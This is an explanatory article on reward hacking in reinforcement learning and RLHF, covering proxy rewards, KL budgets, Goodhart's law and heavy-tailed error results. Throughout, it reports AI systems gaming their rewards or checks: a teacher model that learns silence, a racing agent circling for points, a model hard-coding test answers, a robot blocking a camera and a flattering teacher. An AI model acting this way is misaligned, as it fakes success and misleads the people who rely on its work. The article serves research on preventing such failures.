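# When the highest-reward policy is a bad one to deploy: degenerate optima and the limits of reward maximisation

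## Rewards, proxies and the policy that scores highest

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its actions with a number called the reward and adjusting the system so that high-reward actions become more likely. Researchers developed the method largely on games and control problems, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Since 2019 they have also used it to turn text-predicting language models into assistants that answer questions. In most of these uses the reward is only a proxy for what the designers want, and the behaviour that earns the most reward can be something nobody would release. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which a simulated teacher, rewarded for its student's cheerfulness, learned to answer with silence.

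### Policies and expected reward

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts with the example of a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are "heater on" and "heater off", and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. One policy is to switch the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F, and a worse one is to decide by flipping a coin.

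The same policy can lead to many different histories, because both its own choices and the surroundings may involve chance. The sum of the rewards along one history is the return. Averaging the return over every history the policy can produce, each weighted by its probability, gives the expected return of the policy π:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward-optimal policy is the available policy with the highest J.

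A language model is a policy too, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. When engineers train a chatbot, they usually treat the whole reply as one action with one score and drop the discounting, so the expected return is the average score of the model's replies.

That score is the proxy reward, the number designers use to train or select the system. The proxy approximates the true objective, which is what the designers want. The two can diverge even in a very simple case. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the ice on a lake is safe to walk on, the chatbot has only three possible replies, and the proxy reward increases with warmth and confidence. The figures below are invented.

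| Reply | How often the starting model gives it | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't tell from here. Measure the thickness before you step out, and don't go alone." | 60% | 6 | 8 |
| "Ice conditions vary." | 39% | 4 | 3 |
| "Yes, it's perfectly safe! Have a wonderful walk!" | 1% | 9 | −10 |

Zero in the last column represents how the person would fare with no reply. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue for this kind of reference point, the value people get when designers deploy no agent. They point out that a policy can fall well short of the best possible one and still do good, but that it does harm if it falls below this baseline.

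The starting model, or base policy, has an expected proxy reward of 5.25 and an expected true value of 5.87. A policy's expected proxy reward can't exceed that of the highest-scoring reply, so the reward-optimal policy always gives the third reply, which has a proxy reward of 9 and a true value of −10.

The proxy looked sound beforehand. Across the base policy's replies, the correlation between the two columns is about 0.58, and a designer who read fifty sampled replies would have a 60% chance of never seeing the third. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one on the situations and actions that the base policy produces. The correlation need not hold for other behaviour, and optimising the proxy can destroy it and leave the true reward lower than at the start.

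### Why designers settle for a proxy

A designer can write the reward for a thermostat in one line, but the reward for some tasks is much harder to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and no suitable function is obvious. A simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well on the formula without doing what the person wanted.

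People could score everything the robot does instead of writing a reward formula, but training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which makes direct human scoring "prohibitively expensive". Demonstrations help only when a person can perform the task, and it is hard to show a robot with many joints and an inhuman body how to move. People can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither define nor perform, and learned rewards rely on this ability.

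Researchers disagree about whether a designer's preferences could ever be fully specified. Marklund and colleagues assume that a designer with enough time could write their preferences as a program. With almost no time, the designer is unsure which program would be right, which the paper calls specification uncertainty. On this view, a proxy is an incomplete version of a program that could in principle be completed. Lambert notes that some behavioural economists have argued that preferences don't exist, and that the word is a convenient label for a mixture of habits, norms and duties. If so, there may be no complete program for the proxy to approximate, but designers would still need a proxy.

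According to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), designers either write proxies by hand or infer them from human feedback, which may be noisy, inconsistent or dependent on context. Reward hacking is the usual term for a policy doing well on the proxy and badly on the true reward.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a hand-written reward for a cleaning robot. The owner of a house values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3, but the robot's reward counts clean rooms. The robot therefore gets more reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) than for cleaning only the kitchen (1), even though the owner values the clean kitchen more (3 against 2.5). If the kitchen's value were 2, the conflict would disappear, so whether a simplification is harmless can depend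 on quantities that the designer never wrote down.

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. They prove that, if policies may randomise freely, any two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. Some disagreement between the proxy and the true reward is therefore almost unavoidable, but the two can still share a best policy. A robot with time for all three rooms maximises both rewards by cleaning all three, and its owner would never learn that the proxy was wrong. In the frozen lake example, however, the policy that maximises the proxy is not the best one under the true reward.

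### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

For language models, the standard learned proxy comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano and colleagues showed that RLHF worked with deep neural networks on simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then established the standard method for chatbots with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and the forerunner of ChatGPT. The procedure has four steps.

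1. The current model produces samples, several outputs for the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues began with a GPT-3 that they had already trained to imitate good answers, on about 13,000 prompts.
2. People compare the samples and say which they prefer. OpenAI hired a team of 40 contractors for its labelling, and the rankings covered about 33,000 prompts. In the earlier robot experiments people watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and typically needed three to five seconds to choose.
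3. Engineers train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model so that its outputs get higher numbers from the reward model. This step needs no human labels. For InstructGPT it used 31,000 prompts.

The third step turns choices into scores through a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

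P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If A leads by 1, it predicts that 73% of choices go to A, and if A leads by 3, it predicts 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, and a reward model of this kind has no natural zero. It can rank one reply above another, but a reply's score can't show that the reply is worse than silence, which is the distinction that mattered in the table.

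The method works, which is a large part of the case for maximising reward. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, and across their experiments people judged less than 1% of what the systems did. Labellers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was the same size, about 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Raising the proxy reward as far as these teams did led to real improvement.

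*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes two gaps that remain between the score and the goal. The reward model may not match the labels, and the labels may not match what people actually intend. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge the second gap, saying that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. The first gap matters because most of their comparisons were between outputs of models that had only imitated good answers, and the policy produced by the fourth step may write quite differently. Further optimisation can then raise the proxy reward while lowering the true objective, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimisation.

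RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on rewards that a program can verify, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. These rewards don't rely on a human judge or a learned estimate of quality, but Lambert warns that outputs can still satisfy a checker without serving the purpose of the training.

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without the fourth step. It draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This leaves the model unchanged, and a larger n means stronger selection.

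### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Both methods move behaviour away from the base policy, and researchers measure how far with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new policy π and a base policy π₀ answering the same prompt, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible replies y. For each reply, the formula takes the ratio between its new probability and its old one, takes the natural logarithm of that ratio, and weights the result by how often the new policy gives the reply. The unit is the nat. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero.

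If the base policy gives a certain reply once in 22,026 times and the new policy always gives it, the sum has only one nonzero term, 1 × log(22,026), and the divergence is 10 nats. The base policy gave the reckless reply about the ice one time in a hundred, so a policy that always gives it is only about 4.6 nats away. Because of the logarithm, large changes in behaviour can look small on this scale.

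In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence depends only on n. Gao and colleagues calculate it as log n − (n − 1)/n, so keeping the best of 60,000 outputs gives a divergence of about 10 nats.

Swapping the two policies changes the divergence, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. In the direction written here, it is large when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely does, and infinite if the new policy ever does something that the base policy never does. RLHF training usually subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward to stop the model from drifting from sensible text towards outputs that merely score well.

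### Why not take the maximum?

If the reward exactly measured what the designers want, the policy that maximised it would be the best policy by definition, and any shortfall from it would be a loss. Much of reinforcement learning theory rests on this assumption and uses closeness to the optimum as the measure of a policy's quality.

Even when a reward is roughly right, the policy that scores highest on it may be a bad one to deploy. Many real rewards agree with people's judgement on most of the behaviour that anyone has looked at, and training on them has made systems more useful, so it seems natural to expect the remaining error to make the result only slightly worse. But Cohen and colleagues thought the reward in their teaching experiment plausibly correlated with good outcomes under the base policy and yet, like many rewards, was "not something we truly want maximized".

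## What makes a high-scoring policy unfit to deploy

In that experiment, which Cohen and colleagues published at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, one language model wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. The model was a version of Mistral AI's Mixtral trained only to predict text. The student was this model unchanged. The teacher started as the same model, and reinforcement learning then adjusted how it chose tokens. DistilBERT, a small neural network that classifies text as positive or negative, rated each student reply from 0 to 1, and that rating was the teacher's reward. A conversation ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens, or about 190 words. The teacher's return was the undiscounted sum of the ratings.

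The researchers also limited how far the teacher could depart from ordinary Mixtral. They first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty on each token's KL divergence, but found no setting that worked. A low penalty made no difference once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, and a high one kept it from learning anything. They then designed a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the whole conversation, and gradually raised that budget to 10 or 20 nats during training.

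They trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. Because of that exclusion, the remaining six show how teachers behave once training has raised their reward, but can't be used to estimate how often training raises it.

The teachers with a 20-nat budget learned to say nothing. The student responded with empty replies, which count as neutral and earn 0.5. These teachers also switched from double to single spacing between turns, which left room for more turns. A 10-nat budget was too small for single spacing or for reliably empty replies, but the teachers with that budget still used almost all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

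Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After several empty turns, a text predictor assigns a high probability to another, so staying silent adds almost no divergence. Cohen and colleagues doubled the conversation length to 512 tokens without raising the limit on total divergence. The share of empty turns stayed about the same for teachers allowed 10 nats and rose for those allowed 20. They doubted that a teacher in even one of 22,000 real conversations would keep saying nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." Their theorems concern this gap between a text predictor and the people it imitates.

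The researchers showed pairs of transcripts to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, and asked which teacher was better. It chose ordinary Mixtral over the 20-nat teachers by 88.7% to 11.3%, and over the 10-nat teachers by 84.7% to 15.3%. The margins of error are about four percentage points, so the direction is clear. But the judge was a single, fairly weak model, and it only compared teachers. The results are evidence that training made the teacher worse than the model it started from, but they don't show whether a student would be better off with no teacher.

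### Why silence pays

Silence gets only a middling rating, but it takes up very little of the transcript. The figures below are invented and exclude the opening lines the researchers supplied.

| Teacher's behaviour | Tokens per exchange | Exchanges in 256 tokens | Rating per reply | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful conversation | 42 | 6 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Silence, double-spaced | 8 | 32 | 0.5 | 16 |
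| Silence, single-spaced | 6 | 42 | 0.5 | 21 |
| Brief pleasantries | 16 | 16 | 0.9 | 14.4 |

Even if the student were delighted with every reply, the helpful teacher would earn 6, while eleven silent exchanges already earn 5.5. Better teaching cannot close a gap that large, because the total depends mostly on how many replies fit into the transcript.

One fix would be to give an empty reply a reward of 0, but a teacher that said "Great!" and got back "Thanks!" sixteen times would still earn far more reward than one that explained anything.

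Another fix is to average the ratings instead of adding them. Silence would then score 0.5 and helpful conversation 0.9, which removes the gain from silence but not the gain from flattery. Suppose the student gets something wrong in one of the six exchanges, and that a correction lowers the rating of the next reply to 0.3. The honest teacher's average falls to 0.8, while a teacher that praises the mistake keeps its 0.9. Averaging also creates a new way to score well: a teacher can draw one delighted reply and then talk until the transcript runs out, so that no later reply can lower the average.

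A designer could also keep the reward and change the rules of the conversation, for instance by requiring at least twenty words per turn. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the reward signal is flawed and cases where the environment has too few constraints, and the silent teacher fits either description. The paper describes the boundary as fuzzy, since the reward and the environment together specify the task.

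### The boat that circled for points

The best-known case of reward hacking comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game on which OpenAI trained an agent in 2016. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress round the course. The researchers included it in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

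DeepMind (2020) explains the case as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping rewards can change which policy is optimal unless they are "potential-based". This means that the designer assigns every situation s a number Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course, and the reward for moving from s to s′ is

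F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Under potential-based shaping without discounting, a boat that returns to its starting point has a total shaping reward of zero, because it loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. A target that reappears gives more reward on every lap. According to OpenAI, however, the score came entirely from the targets, with no reward for finishing. Potential-based shaping would have removed the incentive to circle, but the designers would still have needed a reward for winning the race.

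*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists the boat alongside a more recent example, in which a language model passes a program's tests by hard-coding the expected answers. Passing the tests was a proxy for working software, much as hitting the targets was a proxy for racing.

### When the proxy rises and the value falls

The boat race is an example of a bad high-scoring policy, but it isn't a documented case of overoptimisation, which is a claim about the path that training takes. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes the condition as a pair of inequalities. If πₜ is the policy after t steps of optimisation, overoptimisation occurs at a step where

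J_proxy(πₜ₊₁) > J_proxy(πₜ) and J_true(πₜ₊₁) < J_true(πₜ)

OpenAI described the boat's final behaviour but not whether it had raced properly earlier in training. The silent teacher can be compared at three points: ordinary Mixtral, a budget of 10 nats and a budget of 20. GPT-3.5 judged the 10-nat teachers better than the 20-nat ones by 82.3% to 17.7%. If its judgments can stand in for the true objective, quality fell between ordinary Mixtral and 10 nats, and again between 10 and 20.

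Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected human judgements of such a path in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, using a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of summaries. The method worked well at moderate optimisation strength. People preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original posters' own summaries in 61% of comparisons. The figure was 43% for a model about ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries.

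The researchers then optimised policies against an earlier version of their reward model to varying degrees. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, people liked the summaries less and less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

The most heavily optimised policy, which had a KL divergence of about 250 nats from its starting point, wrote garbled summaries to a fixed pattern. Its summary of a complaint about a landlord who hadn't repaired a broken fridge for a month began: "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" All eight printed samples contain the phrase "negatively effecting", three question marks in a row and a misspelling of "thought", and seven end with a plea for help. Six mention an attempted compromise that the human-written summaries don't. Stiennon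 and colleagues note that the samples are long, poor and idiosyncratic but still give "the rough gist of the post". They don't explain why these phrases scored well, beyond saying generally that the reward model had limited capacity and had seen fairly few comparisons, all within a narrow range of summaries.

Some reward hacking doesn't meet the two inequalities. Wahi describes a system that identified defects and explained its findings to a second language model, which judged the explanations. Automatically revising the system's instructions raised the explanations' pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the new wording used vocabulary that the judge favoured. The system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. The proxy rose while the true objective stayed level, so a designer who watched only for falling quality would have missed the problem. An exploit can also be present before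 optimisation starts, in which case there may be no earlier, better policy to return to.

### Rewards that rank policies in opposite orders

Hackability, as Skalse and colleagues define it, involves no path and no training. In exact terms, rewards R₁ and R₂ are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. Ties don't count against them, so one reward may rate two policies equally where the other prefers one of them.

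Their theorem that almost all pairs of rewards are hackable applies to the set of all stochastic policies and to any other set of policies that contains an open set, meaning roughly a policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. They call the two exceptions equivalent rewards, which rank all policies the same way, and trivial rewards, which rate every policy the same. In the abstract, they write more loosely that two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, which leaves out equivalent rewards, such as a proxy that is always double the true reward.

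The proof is short if a policy may toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow one of two plans. Suppose two non-trivial rewards are unhackable. They must share a best policy, because otherwise they would rank the best policy under one and the best policy under the other in opposite orders. For the same reason, they must share a worst policy. We can therefore rescale both rewards so that the best policy scores 100 and the worst scores 0. Suppose a third policy then scores 70 on the proxy and 40 on the true reward. A coin that picks the best policy 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time scores 55 on both. The proxy ranks the third policy above the coin and the true reward ranks it below, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards are unhackable. Any difference between a policy's two scores leads to the same contradiction, so every policy must have the same rescaled score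 on both rewards. For policies that choose afresh in each situation, the proof needs more geometry, but the conclusion is the same.

Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies if we exclude policies that do poorly on the proxy, which training is unlikely to settle on anyway. This is because the policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy score also contain an open set.

For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is always a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs one more condition: when policies are plotted as points according to how often they take each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on one line. If the set contains only "always left", "always right" and a coin toss between them, every non-trivial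 reward either rises or falls along the line, so any two such rewards rank the policies identically or in reverse. The correction is minor, and the main result still holds for richer sets. The paper also shows that a wrong model of the world causes a similar problem even when the reward is right, because an agent that plans in a faulty simulator may prefer policies that do worse in reality.

The theorem covers so many rewards that little can be inferred from it about any one of them. Almost every proxy is hackable, including those used to train chatbots that people find useful. The policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders may differ by a trivial amount, or training may never come near either of them. The definition also counts cases where an excellent policy scores too low on the proxy, and Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate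 change while learning to wash dishes. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also cite Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who wrote deliberately imperfect proxies for nine settings and found that optimisation led to reward hacking in five.

A definition that picks out a bad policy needs a point of comparison. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the one from *Correlated Proxies*, in which a correlated proxy is hackable if

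J_true(π*_proxy) < J_true(π_ref)

where π*_proxy is the reward-optimal policy and π_ref is the reference policy, here the base policy. The frozen lake example qualifies, because its reward-optimal policy has a far lower true value than the starting model. The silent teacher probably qualifies as well. Cohen and colleagues think that its preference for empty replies is "likely reward-optimal", though they haven't proved it, and GPT-3.5 preferred the reference policy.

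A bad summariser may still be worth deploying if the alternative is no summariser. A reader in a hurry might learn more from the garbled sentence about the fridge than from nothing, and the summariser would then do no harm by the no-agent baseline of Marklund and colleagues. They add that even a harmful policy can be far from catastrophic, such as a robot that knocks over a vase. They measure the degree of harm using a second, much lower reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. None of the cases so far is close to that bad.

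### Four ways a measure stops tracking its goal

Definitions of hacking identify a disagreement but don't explain its cause. The cause is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people rely on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

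Regressional Goodhart happens whenever a measure is inexact. In the simplest model, the measure M is the goal G plus random noise, so selecting for a high M selects partly for a high G and partly for lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If G and the noise follow bell curves of equal width, a candidate 4 units above average on the measure will be, on average, 2 units above average on the goal, which is disappointing but still good. A designer who knows this can halve every expectation in advance, which corrects the forecast without changing which candidate comes first. Noise of this kind makes a high-scoring policy less good than it looks, but it doesn't explain a policy as bad as the silent teacher.

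In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. A simplified formula may fit the ordinary range and fail outside it, or the world itself may behave differently beyond some threshold, as when an instrument reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. All three of the main cases belong here. A student's cheerful replies plausibly go with good teaching in ordinary conversations, but the connection no longer holds once both sides have stopped talking. Human racers who hit many targets have usually covered a lot of the course, but a boat can hit many targets without leaving a lagoon. The summarisation reward model had never scored anything like the text that heavy optimisation produced.

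Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention raises a measure without improving what it is meant to track. Good teaching raises test scores, but a teacher can also raise them by altering the records, which doesn't improve learning. Gao and colleagues describe how a reward model could allow something similar. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so the model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and optimisation would then produce longer answers that are no better. Stiennon and colleagues measured a bias of this sort. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but their larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The flattering teacher in the averaging example also fits, because it produces the cheerful reply directly, without the teaching that would normally lead to it.

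Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras. A policy that reaches a high-scoring region by trial and error isn't an adversary in this sense, because it doesn't need to model the designer or the measure. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that their measurements might not apply to systems capable of such strategies.

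### Two neighbouring failures

Reward tampering means that an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward, for example by interfering with a sensor or with the memory that stores the score. The silent teacher didn't tamper with anything, because DistilBERT rated each empty reply as it normally would and the sum was correct. A language model that hard-codes answers to pass its tests is also gaming an intact measure, but it would be tampering if it rewrote the tests.

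Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the line between tampering and other exploits "somewhat imprecise". They mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera. This left the camera intact but made its picture misleading, so the reward model wrongly rewarded the robot. The distinction still matters for repairs, because improving the formula for the score does little good if the agent can overwrite the result.

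Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is right. A system learns another goal that coincided with the reward during training, and it continues to pursue that goal competently in situations where the two differ. For example, suppose an AI teacher is rewarded for what students learn, and the students in its training set say thank you only when they have understood. The teacher might learn to seek thanks. With students who are polite but still confused, it would then stop explaining as soon as they thanked it.

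A designer can tell this failure from a bad optimum by scoring the unwanted behaviour with the training reward. The thank-you teacher would score badly with the confused students, so more training on such students should help. The silent teacher, the circling boat and the garbled summaries all scored extremely well, so more training on the same reward would reinforce them.

### Degenerate and condescending

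A high-scoring policy can be unfit to deploy for two largely unrelated reasons. It may be degenerate, meaning it repeats a narrow trick that earns reward without doing the job. It may also be condescending, meaning it wrongs the person it addresses by withholding an answer or an honest opinion as though they couldn't use it or didn't deserve it.

The boat's only fault is that its policy is degenerate. It communicates with nobody, and OpenAI called its behaviour "harmless and amusing" in the setting of a video game. A policy counts as degenerate only if its trick no longer serves the intended purpose. Repetition alone doesn't make it so, since a thermostat follows one crude rule for years and does exactly what its owner wants.

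A flattering teacher could be condescending without being degenerate. It might write fluent, varied replies closely fitted to each student's work and still tell every student that a wrong answer was right. In the silence experiment, GPT-3.5 compared the teachers for complexity and unpredictability, and chose ordinary Mixtral over the 20-nat teachers by 96% to 4%. This kind of comparison easily detects a silent teacher, but it would probably not detect a flattering one.

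The silent teacher seems to have both faults, though the evidence for the second is thin. Cohen and colleagues wrote that the teacher's silence "would probably seem condescending", but this is their own reading of the transcripts. The student was a language model, and the researchers didn't ask any person how the silence would feel. Silence isn't always an insult either, since someone who wants to think aloud may be glad of a teacher who waits.

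A student who asks for help and gets a blank line has a legitimate complaint, whatever produced the line, because they could reasonably expect an answer. One could also object that condescension is an attitude, and that a network trained to collect sentiment ratings has none. That may be a reason not to blame the network, but it doesn't remove the student's complaint.

Some of the over-optimised summaries show how one trick can lead to both faults. One Reddit user had lost a job almost a year earlier, was deep in debt and wanted advice on finding the motivation to look for work. The summary described a "kid" who "stubbornly" put off job-hunting, and included a request for a way to change this "selfish/lazy attitude". The same template produced a rude remark about a landlord in the fridge sample, but here the rude remark was about the person asking for help.

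## Why selecting for a high score also selects for error

An output can score highly because it is good or because the score is wrong about it. Let U be an output's proxy reward, V its true value and X the error, so that

U = V + X

The equation holds by definition because X is the difference between the proxy and the truth. Selecting outputs for high U favours large values of both V and X, as in regressional Goodhart. What we can infer about V from a very high score depends on how often large errors occur and whether they tend to come with good outputs or bad ones.

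### When a high score is still good news

Suppose V and X are independent and both follow bell curves (normal distributions) centred on zero. Gao and colleagues give the expected true value of an output with score u:

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a score of 4 implies an expected true value of 2, as before. The even split comes from the shape of the bell curve, on which one large deviation is much rarer than two moderate ones together. If both variances are 1, V = 2 and X = 2 is about 55 times as likely as V = 0 and X = 4.

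The same halving applies to a policy trained within a KL budget. In this model, the best use of K nats raises the average proxy reward by 2√K and the average true value by √K. A budget of 4 nats raises them by 4 and 2, and a budget of 100 nats raises them by 20 and 10. More optimisation therefore always increases the true value, but only by half as much as the proxy reward.

### Heavy tails and light tails

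The tail of a distribution describes how quickly the probability of extreme values shrinks. An error X has a heavy tail if, for every positive number s, however small,

e^(sx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

The error has a heavy tail if the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Incomes and stock-market returns are standard examples of heavy tails. A tail is light if it shrinks at least as fast as some exponential, as the bell curve's does.

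In the table below, V follows a bell curve with variance 1. In both columns, the error has mean 0 and variance 1, so the correlation between U and V is 0.71. The columns differ only in the shape of the error distribution, which in the last column has the heavy-tailed density 2/(π(1 + x²)²).

| Proxy score U | Expected V, bell-curve error | Expected V, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
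| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.04 |

Up to a score of about 3, the heavy-tailed proxy is as good as the other or slightly better. Beyond that, a higher score tends to mean a lower true value. An error above 20 occurs about once in 38,000 outputs, while a true value of even 10 is so rare that nobody would ever sample one. An output that scores 20 is therefore almost certainly an ordinary one with a huge error.

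Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result. They assume that V and X are independent, that V has a finite average, and that the tail of X is both heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of V. (They also need X to be "subexponential", a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed.) Then, as the threshold t grows,

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V]

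so the most extreme selection does no better than picking outputs at random.

The proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges and shows that three of them are negligible when U is above t. A very negative V would require an even larger error X to compensate, which is too unlikely. A V close to t is too unlikely because V has the lighter tail. A moderately large V combined with a moderately large X is also unlikely, because with heavy tails a large sum usually comes from one extreme term. The remaining range contains the ordinary values of V. Across this range, the tail of X is so flat that an error of t is barely less likely than an error of t − 1, so learning that U is above t leaves the relative probabilities of these values almost unchanged.

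Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although V falls back only to its average. The argument first appeared in the post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which explains the name by analogy with catastrophic forgetting. In catastrophic forgetting, a neural network loses a skill completely but does not become much worse than random at it.

They also proved the opposite result for light tails. If the tail of X shrinks faster than any exponential, X is independent of V, and V has no upper limit, then E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit as t rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out the borderline case, an exponential error, for a true value distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. The expected true value rises with the score until the score reaches 1, then stays constant because every further point of score is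 error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show that the effect of selection depends on whether the value V or the error X has the heavier tail. If both follow power laws, the correlation between score and value among the highest scorers approaches 1 when V has the heavier tail and turns negative when X does. They derive a rough warning from a case with a bounded goal and power-law error. With a correlation of 0.99 between score and value, selecting more strictly than the top 14% may be counterproductive, and safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures depend on the power law, and a designer could be far more selective if the error followed a bell curve.

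### Unlimited reward at almost no divergence

RLHF usually restrains the policy with a KL penalty, but Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty does not always protect against rare, enormous errors. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the base policy, then for any target reward, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

The construction takes a very high threshold t and raises the probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. Each of those outputs scores above t, so together they add at least about c to the average reward. The table below assumes that the base policy's score exceeds t once in t³ outputs.

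| Threshold t | Frequency under the base policy | Frequency under the new policy | Added average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| A million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |
| A billion | 1 in 10²⁷ | 1 in a million | 1,500 | 0.00005 |

The divergence is roughly the new frequency multiplied by the logarithm of the factor by which it has risen. That factor is huge, but its logarithm is small, and as the threshold rises, the frequency shrinks faster than the logarithm grows. With a light tail, such as one where the score exceeds t with probability e^(−t), the divergence in the first row would be about 9.9 nats instead of 0.15, and it would be no lower at higher thresholds.

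The policy in the last row departs from the base policy only one time in a million. If the true value V has a light tail, a change this small barely changes the average of V, even though the proxy reward rises sharply. The result also applies to language models because each token is appended to the text and the reward depends only on the finished reply.

Kwa and colleagues proved that with light-tailed, independent error, the optimal policy's expected true value grows without limit as engineers relax the KL penalty. The bell-curve example, where V rises as √K, is one such case.

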